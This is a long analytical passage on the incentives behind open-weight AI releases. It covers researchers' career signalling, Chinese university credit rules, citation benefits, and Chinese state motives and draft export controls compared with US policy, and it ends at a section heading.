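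The study therefore covers only GitHub users who moved. Of the 22,896 movers, 7,211 changed employer at about the same time and the rest did not. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck counted contributions to projects with a single author, because an employer can credit all of that work to one person. They then compared the changes in the two groups:

effect = change in job movers' activity during the search period − change in other movers' activity over the same months before their move

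Job movers were about 12% more active than this comparison would predict. The difference reached almost 25% between 10 and 14 months before the move, when people would be preparing applications. After the move, they contributed less than the others. The extra activity was about twice as large in the best-paid programming languages as in other languages on the same pay list. Most of it went into projects that no other user had bookmarked or copied, though some of these were websites displaying existing work, which nobody would need to copy.

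The timing and the choice of languages both fit signalling, but the size of the effect is less certain. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck chose a search period of 15 months partly because activity was high in those months, which makes an effect easier to find. They also inferred moves and job changes from user profiles recorded about every six months. But some people in the comparison group probably changed jobs without updating their profiles, which would hide part of the effect.

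People moving to universities increased their activity by about 18%, compared with 11% for everyone else. But the published table gives the same estimates for people leaving universities, while the discussion reports no significant difference by previous employer. One column is probably wrong, so the university result needs checking. People who joined Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple or Microsoft showed no clear increase. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck suggest that these recruits already had strong enough credentials, which is probably true of many researchers at frontier laboratories.

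### What scientists give up to publish

Frontier researchers are salaried employees, so industrial scientists may be a better comparison than volunteer programmers. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) examines whether companies that let their scientists publish can pay them less. Scientists who enjoy taking part in open research might accept lower pay. But a company that takes part may also learn of discoveries sooner and share the profits with its staff. The most able scientists also tend to get both more money and more freedom, so comparing different people's pay doesn't show how much each would give up for that freedom.

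Stern asked biologists who were finishing their first research posts about every job offer they had received. Comparing offers made to the same person holds ability constant. Companies that allowed publication offered 25% less on average, though Stern also describes the figure as a 25% premium for jobs without publication, which would be a discount of 20%. The sample was small, and the result depended on making the comparison this way.

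Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in hypothetical jobs with and without the chance to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to see it as a burden. More capable scientists wanted more money to give it up. A company that bars publishing can therefore save on wages by hiring scientists who do not mind, but it will probably miss some of the best candidates.

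Sauermann and Roach point out that researchers who value open science may accept lower pay indefinitely, while those who publish to attract job offers will later want a pay rise or leave. If most AI researchers publish to attract offers, letting them publish makes them cheaper to hire but harder to keep.

### What weights add to a reputation

Lerner and Tirole's conditions apply less well to the staff of a frontier laboratory. Most of the attention a prominent model gets goes to the company. Open-source code usually comes with a history of who changed what, but a file of weights doesn't, because the work of everyone who prepared data, designed the model or ran the training ends up in the same numbers. Outsiders have to learn about individual contributions from technical reports, published code, talks and gossip.

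One engineer in a team of hundreds also has little effect on whether the model succeeds. Success depends heavily on chips and money, so a good model is weaker evidence of its staff's talent if it comes from a rich laboratory than if it comes from a poor one. In Spiegel's model, a large budget would raise *p*₀, the chance that people without much talent succeed.

The individual reward is therefore probably largest for team leaders and people known for a particular method. It is probably also large for outsiders who adapt a released model under their own names, much like the single authors in the GitHub study. These outsiders benefit from the original release but have no influence over it. Many of them may be early in their careers, when a signal is most valuable. One developer at the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were PhD students.

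That guess comes from *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. The paper also cites earlier research showing that 1% of models on Hugging Face receive 99% of downloads, and that users crowd around a new model before moving to the next. This switching looks like the fads Lerner and Tirole described, though users would also switch if the newer model were simply better.

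Researchers can earn much of this recognition without releasing the weights, because their employer can publish a technical report that lists them as authors. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the right to publish papers, which is closer to publishing a report than to giving away the finished product. Releasing weights adds to researchers' recognition when outsiders could not otherwise check a claim or build on the work. A developer at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, told Linåker and colleagues that with a purely internal model "no one will know how good your model is." This is a serious problem for a little-known team in Bangkok but a much smaller one for OpenAI, because anyone can test its closed models through hosted access.

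### How researchers can influence an owner

A company can keep the final say even in a project built largely by volunteers. Linåker and colleagues found that BigScience, which brought together over 1,000 volunteers to build the BLOOM language model, left final authority with the chief science officer of Hugging Face. Researchers who want a model released usually have to make sure its owner benefits from the release.

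Researchers have the most obvious leverage in recruitment. An interviewee from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said that its open-source strategy helped it attract top people who might otherwise have preferred industry. Stern's results would predict this for an employer that competes with better-paying companies. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, a 2025 commentary, argues that Chinese laboratories with corporate backing attract academics by offering both industry salaries and the freedom to keep exchanging ideas openly. It offers no hiring data, so the argument is plausible but untested.

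The interviews cannot settle the question either, because all 14 projects had released models. They include no laboratory that had the same trouble hiring but kept its models closed.

Releasing weights could save a laboratory money by making researchers easier to recruit. As a rough example, a laboratory might spend $200 million a year on researchers' pay and have to pay 25% more if it stopped releasing weights. Releasing them would then save it $50 million a year. That saving could exceed the lost access fees at a laboratory with few paying customers, but not at one that earns billions from hosted access. It would be smaller if researchers were content with technical reports.

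Very rich companies can try to attract researchers with high pay instead. The same commentary describes Meta offering AI researchers packages of $100 million in 2025. The following year, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company with enough money can recruit researchers without continuing to release its models' weights.

Employed researchers can press for open releases by threatening to leave. The threat is strongest when a more open rival wants to hire them and can use what they know. People who worked on BigScience later took code and techniques from it to Mistral and Cohere, so at least some of this knowledge is useful at other companies. These threats are hard to document because they usually stay private, and a company that gives in can present the release as its own strategy.

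Owners also have a reason to keep their staff anonymous. Lerner and Tirole mention that Apple stopped crediting key programmers in its products in 1999, partly for fear that competitors would poach them. They add that visibility attracts talented people and motivates existing staff. A laboratory that names its researchers in a widely read report gets both effects, whether or not it publishes the weights.

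Technical reports give researchers some influence, because the details they persuade the company to include determine how much others can reproduce. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 but not its training data or training software, which gave researchers elsewhere a chance to build their reputations by supplying the missing parts. Teams at Ant Group and Hugging Face set out to recreate R1's abilities, and the Ant Group developer said that sharing what DeepSeek had left out was part of the motivation.

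When company leaders explain a release, they do not always mention their researchers. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying of Llama that "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". Another developer at SCB 10X traced the company's open Thai model to its head of AI strategy, who wanted Thai people to be able to build models that understood their culture. In both accounts, company leaders drove the release. Executives have little reason to publicize pressure from their staff, but without other evidence of such pressure, researchers' personal gains are a weak explanation for a release.

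## How universities and research funders reward open releases

Universities teach many of the people who build models and can reward open-source work with marks, degrees and promotions. The clearest attempt to make them do this comes from China.

### China's request to its universities

In August 2025 the State Council, the executive branch of China's central government, published its opinions on *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Item 11 encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to recognise it among the achievements of their academic staff.

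Item 11 encourages universities to give credit for open-source contributions but does not require it. The State Council did not define a contribution, set a deadline or suggest how much credit to give, although the same document sets a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Item 11 promotes open tools and datasets as well as models, so a university could follow it by giving students credit for fixing bugs, without anyone releasing weights.

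The education ministry and four other agencies could have turned the request into a rule in their *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April. The plan encourages teachers and students to join open-source development and mentions "achievement certification" in online learning communities, but it contains no rule on course credit or faculty evaluation for such work. The ministry has used formal criteria to get universities to act on other priorities. A policy digest from China University of Mining and Technology, *高校改革与发展参考* (2026), reports that the ministry has added technology transfer to the assessment of the country's elite "Double First-Class" universities.

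Shanghai's 2025 plan for open-source development, *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案*, goes further in what it proposes. It would "explore" counting contributions in student awards, job recommendations, and the assessment of research teams and whole disciplines. It proposes the same for recommendations for postgraduate study without the entrance exam, which would matter far more to most students than a few course credits. The plan also encourages city-owned companies to consider contributions when they promote staff.

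Beijing has a firmer rule, but it applies to engineers, not professors. *北京市人工智能专业职称评价办法*, the city's standards for professional titles in AI, lists 11 kinds of achievement. Applicants need two for the title of engineer and three for senior engineer, and employers are to use the titles in deciding posts and pay. One of the 11 is helping to open-source the technology of a leading Chinese large model, or helping to build a model for a particular industry, with use in at least three settings. Applicants for senior engineer must rank among the top three contributors. An applicant can meet this condition with a closed industry model.

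### What a student earns

The computing school at Zhejiang University of Technology does name open-source code in its graduate assessment rules, *研究生综合素质测评办法* (2026). The yearly scores are a main basis for scholarships, honours and job recommendations, though not for course credit. The school scores open-source code like a prize in a university-level contest:

| Achievement | Points |
|---|---|
| Paper in a top-ranked international journal | 20 |
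| Paper at a top-ranked conference | 18 |
| First prize in a national technology contest | 10 |
| Invention patent, published and granted | 4 or 8, depending on the type of degree |
| Founding a company | 3 |
| Open-source code | 1 to 3 |

A student would need six top-scoring contributions to match one conference paper. Winning an event at a university sports meeting earns 4 points, although these count toward a separate, capped part of the assessment. The open-source clause may be older than item 11, since the Zhejiang rules replace a 2023 version.

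Under *计算机学院专业课学分冲抵规则* (2025), students at Beijing Institute of Technology's computing school can use points from contests, innovation projects, papers and technical achievements to replace an elective or, in software engineering, a required internship. One point earns a pass and four earn the top grade. The annex does not list open-source work, but the school could add it to the existing system.

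Some Chinese programmes predate the State Council's request. *OpenRank contribution evaluation method and empirical study in open-source course* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to grade students at East China Normal University based on their network of collaboration with other developers. *Open Source Education*, a chapter on practice in 2024, describes a summer programme in which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute brings students into open-source projects. So the existence of a course or a points rule is not evidence that item 11 caused it.

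None of these rules directly rewards a company for publishing weights. They could lead outsiders to do more work, which in Habibi's analysis gives a developer with a small lead more reason to release. The effect is probably small, because each contribution earns only three points.

### Credit in other countries

Western funders mostly allow credit for software but don't prioritize it. Since 2013 the US National Science Foundation has let grant applicants list "products", including software and datasets, where it once asked for publications. Britain's Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment that steers public research money, also accepts software and datasets. Universities choose what to submit, and they still submit overwhelmingly publications. The professors on the assessment panels have had much more practice grading articles than code.

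The gap in credit between papers and software matters less in AI than in many fields, because a model usually comes with a paper. Researchers have cited Meta's report on the first LLaMA model more than 10,000 times, and a hiring committee can count those citations without a special rule for models. People who maintain code or clean data but aren't named on a prominent paper have more to gain from a rule that counts software.

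A paper can collect citations even when the model's weights stay private. OpenAI's GPT-4 report has more than 10,000. Releasing the weights also lets others use the model in their own experiments, and academics have strong reasons to want that whether or not they get credit for it.

### Why academics want the weights

Researchers who study how a model reaches an answer need to record the numbers passing between its layers, and often to change them to see the effect. Hosted services rarely allow this. Testing how easily retraining removes a model's safeguards requires retraining it, and repeating an old experiment requires the exact model used the first time.

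Hosted access is unreliable for reproducing research. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted about a hundred papers that had used it. After complaints, OpenAI chose to keep it available to researchers.

Academics therefore benefit mainly from weights that others have paid to train. This gives them a reason to support open releases by others, and they can argue for them when they advise governments or sign open letters. All they can offer a company in return is research it might use and citations to its reports.

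Most estimates of how openness affects citations come from biology. In *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, Piwowar and Vision (2013) compared 10,555 papers that had produced data on gene activity. Those with public data received about 9% more citations, after adjusting for the journal, the date, the number of authors and other differences. An earlier study by Piwowar and colleagues found 69% more citations, but it covered only 85 cancer trials and made fewer adjustments. Even the 9% estimate may be too high if better scientists are more willing to share their data.

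*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) uses a better test because the scientists it studied did not choose when to be open. The chemical company DuPont restricted the use of certain genetically engineered mice until it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999. The study compares citations to papers on those mice, before and after the agreements, with citations to papers on other engineered mice. Follow-on research increased, and much of the increase came from newcomers and new lines of work. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and kept under contract than on genes that had always been public.

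The effect of publishing one more set of weights is probably smaller, because a computer scientist who cannot get OpenAI's weights can often use Qwen or Kimi instead, whereas a biologist who needed a particular gene could not use a different one. The gain should be largest when a model can do something no earlier open model could, which is also when misuse is hardest to predict.

### What China got when it paid for papers

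China has already tried rewarding researchers for countable output, such as journal papers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) draws on 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities, covering 1999 to 2016. The universities offered between $30 and $165,000 for a paper in a journal indexed by the Web of Science, a citation database. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from about $26,000 in 2008 to about $44,000 in 2016. The documents show what universities offered, but not how researchers responded.

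*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009 with the dates on which each country introduced new rewards for publishing. Cash bonuses were associated with about 46% more submissions but no matching rise in accepted papers. If acceptances stayed level, the acceptance rate would have fallen by almost a third, and editors and reviewers would have read more submissions without accepting more papers. Rewards tied to career advancement were associated with more published papers as well as more submissions.

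Countries that introduced bonuses were often expanding their research in other ways, which weakens the comparison. *Science* also has room for only so many papers, so acceptances there could not have risen much even if the work had improved everywhere. The comparison is still good evidence that cash bonuses can increase submissions without a visible rise in quality.

Something similar happened with patents. In *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* (2015), Dang and Motohashi estimated that subsidies had raised Chinese companies' patent counts by more than 30% and found that some applicants narrowed their claims in response.

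In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying staff directly for indexed papers, and to judge researchers on a few representative works instead of their total number of papers. The effect on research quality is hard to determine because the pandemic disrupted research in the same months. Compliance has been uneven. In October 2025 six government departments were still trying to end "papers-only" evaluation of young academics, according to *京津冀高校教师发展工作通讯* (2026), a newsletter on faculty development. In March 2026 Hunan Open University (湖南开放大学) decided to pay 50 yuan (about $7) per point for the previous year's papers, books and other outputs.

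The Zhejiang school still grades some papers by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal rankings. According to the China University of Mining and Technology digest, the academy's library has said it will no longer update those rankings. A direct instruction from two ministries has left this much of the old system in place after six years, so a sentence of encouragement will probably change little at universities that were not already interested.

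### What counting repositories or downloads would produce

A repository is a project's folder on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. If a university gave credit for each one, students would split a single project into several. They would also upload slightly altered copies of well-known models, since compressing a published model or converting it to another file format takes little work and creates a new repository. AI coding tools make both practices even easier.

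Even a small reward can attract low-quality contributions. In 2020 the cloud company DigitalOcean offered a T-shirt to people who submitted four changes to open-source projects during Hacktoberfest, its annual event. So many people sent trivial edits that within days the company limited the event to projects that had agreed to take part. Volunteer maintainers had to read and reject the edits. A badly designed credit rule would also create extra work for maintainers, who would have no say in the rule.

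Download counts are easy to inflate with a script. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, can also be faked, and He et al. (2024) identified about 4.5 million suspected fakes. Even accurate download counts would be a poor way to reward work on frontier models, because small models account for most downloads. A student rewarded for downloads would do better to publish a small, convenient model than to help with a large one.

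Some existing rules contain better tests. Hunan Open University counts a patent only if its inventor can prove four consecutive years of maintenance fees, which few people would pay for a patent they filed just to collect points. Credit for software could similarly depend on whether others still use the project some years later. But four years is longer than a typical master's degree, so this test could work for faculty promotion but not for course credit. Beijing's requirement of use in three settings can be checked sooner, though a friendly company could vouch for use that hardly took place.

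The Apache results suggest a more practical measure for students, since contributors' pay rose with their rank in the project and not with the amount of code they contributed. A university could give credit when a project's maintainers promote a student or accept a substantial change, which would leave the judgement to people who can read the code. Maintainers would face some lobbying from students, but students could not earn the credit just by uploading more code.

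## How the Chinese state encourages and limits open releases

Course credit is among the weakest rewards the Chinese state can offer. The state can also finance chip makers, subsidize computing, buy finished models and decide what technology a company may send abroad. Much of this support would be equally useful to a company that kept its weights private, so we first need to establish what the state gains from publication itself.

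### What the state gains from open weights

One possible motive for open releases is a shortage of computing power. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that when Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for the shortage. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

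*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an August 2025 interview in which Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that opening the weights helps a company find customers but does not improve the base model. The savings from open releases may instead come from other Chinese laboratories building on a published model without repeating the same expensive work. Most of that saving goes to the publisher's competitors, so the government has a better reason than the company to want publication.

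Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Takshashila Institution in India, reject the related claim that Chinese laboratories publish weights because they lack the chips to serve their own users. They point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies, and to Alibaba, which has the country's largest cloud and releases the most models. Alibaba is a poor test, because free models bring customers to its cloud whether or not chips are scarce. The idle capacity is better evidence, and it weakens the case that Moonshot published Kimi K3 because it lacked chips, unless the idle machines were unsuitable for such a large model or too expensive to rent.

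Published weights also help Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is CUDA, the software platform most AI developers write for. Once a popular model is public, Huawei's engineers can adapt it to Huawei's chips without the developer's help, and customers have one less reason to insist on Nvidia. Liang has said that Chinese products are rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and China cannot make enough of them. The State Council backed work on AI chips and their software in item 9 of its 2025 "AI+" opinions. Publishing weights lets every chip maker start adapting the model at once, which a laboratory could not achieve by sharing them privately with Huawei.

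A third benefit is control over sensitive data. A government office that uses a foreign company's hosted model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access. With a closed Chinese model, the data would stay in China and the office could inspect the model, but it could still lose access. An office that has the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified files. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites.

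This explains why the state wants the weights but not why it would let everyone else have them, since a ministry could buy or demand a private copy. Publication mainly lets thousands of smaller offices use the model without negotiating for access and choose who installs it.

### Influence abroad

Open models also give China something to offer other countries. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". At the conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to narrow the AI gap between developing and richer countries. Xi also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries.

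Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China founded more than a decade ago. The bank has to arrange financing for each project, but the new organization's members can already download the models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

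Zhang may be too optimistic, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. China's influence has to come from things it can withhold, such as cloud services, technical help and the next model. Stanford HAI notes that Huawei already markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in sub-Saharan Africa, including South Africa.

Xi's speech endorsed open source less strongly than its line on the subject suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the first of Xi's four views on AI concerned openness, but the second called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and the speech closed with a warning about loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness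 and control and has not decided how to balance them.

### Encouragement and money

Official support for open models consists mostly of encouragement. In the "AI+" opinions, the State Council calls AI an "international public good" and promises to push for open-source technology. It also calls for more public funding, "patient capital" and government purchasing to support AI in general, without specifying amounts. Companies can ignore this language without breaking any rule, but it has some force in China because ministries and local governments look to it when they write their own plans.

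The largest sums go to chips. Kotasthane and colleagues put state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, about three times what the United States allocated under its CHIPS Act. The third round of China's national chip fund raised $47.5 billion in May 2024. This spending makes open models more useful to the state because they can help sell the chips it has funded, but chip makers get the money whether or not anyone publishes weights.

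Model developers benefit more directly from computing vouchers, which provincial governments offer to cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a training run for a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million in 2026. At that cost, a voucher without a cap would save the developer $40 million to $100 million. The vouchers do not reward openness itself, because a developer that kept its weights private would save just as much. They could still lead a company to release its weights, because lower costs reduce its need to charge for access.

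Some local governments reserve support for organizations that work with open-source communities, according to Stanford HAI. This resembles a subsidy for open releases, but a company can work with these communities without publishing its best model.

State investors have also invested in some laboratories. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which grew out of Tsinghua University, has raised money from state entities, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek began with money from a hedge fund. In October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A laboratory that can raise that much from companies does not depend on vouchers, although it still needs the government's goodwill.

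Government purchasing gives open models a clearer advantage, because officials with confidential data want to run models on their own machines. But the licence for DeepSeek's R1 lets anyone use it for free, so when a city adopts the model, DeepSeek earns money only if the city pays DeepSeek for installation or support, which other companies can also provide.

### What local officials gain

Local governments pay for much of this support. The Communist Party appoints and promotes their leaders, who therefore benefit from achievements that their superiors notice. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) studied China's provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) looked at rank within the party's Central Committee and found no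 reward for growth. Education, ties to senior leaders and the tax revenue a province collected mattered more.

A successful AI company could help an official under either account, because it brings investment and pays taxes. It also attracts attention from national leaders. After DeepSeek's V3 model became widely known, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium. An open release can bring this kind of attention quickly, since people anywhere can test the model and confirm the company's claims.

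Local officials gain mainly from having an AI company in their city, and they would gain from a successful closed model too. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed but still employs people and pays taxes. Publishing weights may even cost a city some revenue if cloud companies elsewhere collect the access fees. Officials therefore have a much stronger reason to support a local AI company than to care whether it publishes its weights.

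Provincial governments may unintentionally encourage open releases by subsidizing local AI companies. When many provinces back their own companies, the country ends up with more laboratories than the market can support, as happened with makers of solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. Few of these can have had much of a lead over the free alternatives, and in Habibi's model, a company with only a small lead does better by publishing its weights.

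### What the state can forbid

Webster has no doubt that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". It could just tell the company not to. The formal rules are less settled, and accounts of China's "tiered governance" often mix existing rules with proposed ones.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, on AI | Law |
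| Registration before exporting listed AI technology | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Export restrictions on large models and agents | Draft, open for comment until 15 November 2026 |
| General AI law | On the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, with no official draft |
| Limits on foreign downloads of weights | Press reports of discussions in July 2026 |
| Three tiers of control for open-source technology | A law professor's proposal from May 2026 |

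Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. China's stricter AI rules apply mainly to services that operate inside the country, where developers must control what their chatbots tell the public. Those rules have not stopped companies from posting weights on an American website.

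In early July 2026, reports emerged that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that officials asked about restricting transfers of training data and whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences, according to a Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. Moonshot was not among the companies named, and on 27 July it published the weights of K3, the most capable Chinese release of the summer, a day ahead of schedule.

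Analysts had expected China to become more cautious. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026), thought China might come to see near-frontier models as "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". The concern was that such models would match the hacking and biological abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model.

Chinese scholars had already suggested how to limit releases without ending them. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed three levels of control:

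- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file it with a regulator.
- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers of core technology with a bearing on national security would in principle keep it closed, or open it only within a strictly controlled group.

The court hosted the discussion but did not adopt the proposal. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of forbidden releases that includes any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the last condition would cover most good coding models. Huang's list would block the release of far more current frontier models than the ministry has proposed blocking.

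By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. This suggests official interest, but state media also put forward ideas that never become rules.

### The October 2026 export rules

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled technologies, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

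Stan summarizes the draft AI rules from a post by Yuyuan Tantian. Companies could not export large models trained on what China classifies as "core data", and models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The draft's thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban the export of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

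Open releases face much looser rules. The ministries exclude technology that is already public, so the draft does not apply to K3. For new releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said developers who open-source AI technology would receive automatic licences and could in effect export it as soon as they filed. Chen's middle tier would have required a security assessment first.

How hard the rules are on a company would depend on how its model reaches foreign users. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports the ministry's answers:

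| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access, through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
| Open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Other installation abroad | Export, needing an ordinary licence |

A developer might therefore find it legally easier to release a model openly than to install a private copy for a foreign bank, which would give it a modest incentive to publish. This incentive would matter most to a company like Moonshot if it wanted to supply its next model only to foreign cloud providers that agreed to share revenue.

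Two points in the draft could change this. The ministry speaks of "open-sourcing" technology, and officials might not accept a licence like K3's, which requires large hosts to negotiate, as open source. The draft also lists AI-driven generation of malicious code as a prohibited technology and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities as a restricted one, and a strong general model can do both. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, it could not get an automatic licence, and the draft would work much like Huang's list.

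The notice already requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, and this rule applies until the final list takes effect. To register, they must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no fixed recipients and often no price. But on 22 October, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

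The required information does not include safety test results, and six days would leave little time for thorough testing. But the ministry can now learn of a listed release before the weights are public, and it could later use the same procedure to demand test results or delay a release.

### A state strategy or a company choice?

Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights a calculated strategy. A US congressional commission, which Kotasthane and colleagues quote, went further and called China's open-source approach "a coherent doctrine". The government does have motives for supporting open releases, and officials have openly stated several of them, but it could benefit from these releases without having started them.

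The order of events suggests that this happened with DeepSeek. Stanford HAI found that the company succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that senior leaders acknowledged it only after V3 had made it well known. The State Council's "AI+" opinions came eight months later. Kotasthane and colleagues also see no evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek's breakthrough and think Beijing recognized the value of a trend already under way. DeepSeek probably could not have built its models without the research, computing infrastructure and engineering education that the state had funded for years, but that funding would have supported closed models equally well.

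Companies also behave as if they have a choice. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models back, both after years of official praise for open source. If Beijing had ordered companies to publish, two of the country's largest technology companies would be defying it in public. Cheung and Wang accept that companies have their own commercial reasons, so they disagree with Stanford HAI mainly about emphasis. (Webster's article is not an independent vote on this question, since Webster was a co-author of the Stanford brief.)

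Because the Chinese state allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not regard them as an unacceptable risk. Officials probably do not fear that dissidents will use open models, because the state already monitors the platforms on which people would have to organize, and the best models need very expensive hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change their minds. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that officials are also calm because few people have the hardware to do serious damage with these models, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. That reasoning would weaken if running large models became cheaper or if Chinese models overtook American ones.

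Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, once three conditions are met. The hundreds of Chinese developers will have shrunk to five to eight large companies that Beijing can coordinate. Foreign customers will depend on Chinese clouds enough to start paying when the free models stop. And open models from other countries will be holding down American prices without China's help. They describe one possible restriction as a capability threshold above which companies need a licence to deploy models abroad. The ministries proposed something close to that only two months after the forecast, before foreign customers were locked in, so Kotasthane and colleagues either predicted too late a date or were too confident that commercial conditions would come first. The automatic licence for open releases is the main part of the forecast that still holds.

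They also argue that China never restricted exports of solar panels, despite dominating the market, because it made its money by selling them everywhere. The October draft adds 12 solar manufacturing technologies to the list, but not the panels. With a language model, the product and the technology are harder to separate, because anyone who downloads the weights gets a finished product that they can also retrain or use to generate training data for a rival. If Beijing wants to protect its AI industry as it now proposes to protect its solar industry, it will eventually have to decide whether weights count as a product or a technology.

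## How the United States, Europe and smaller states encourage open releases

China's draft export rules would give open releases an automatic licence. The United States and the European Union also treat open models more leniently than closed ones, but only the EU excludes the most capable models from this leniency. Smaller states encourage open releases mostly by paying for national models.

### What Washington offers

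The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* has a section on open models, which argues that they free start-ups from dependence on one provider, let businesses and public bodies keep sensitive data to themselves, and make rigorous academic experiments possible. It also describes them as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. But it lets developers decide whether to release their models.

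The plan recommends modest actions: a market where start-ups and academics could rent computing without long contracts, more resources for a pilot programme that shares computing and data with researchers, a new federal research plan, and meetings to help small businesses adopt open models. None of these pays a company for publishing weights, and cheaper computing would help a start-up with a closed model just as much. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* argues that the country also needs to invest in organizations whose other business does not conflict with releasing strong open models.

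One such investment followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million in chips and software, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models. The money is specifically for building fully open models for scientists, with training data and code as well as weights. But the $152 million is spread over five years, and Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a single frontier training run costs about $200 million. The grant can therefore sustain an open research laboratory but not pay for training an open frontier model. Nvidia's contribution also gets more scientists working on its chips.

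### The dispute over Chinese models

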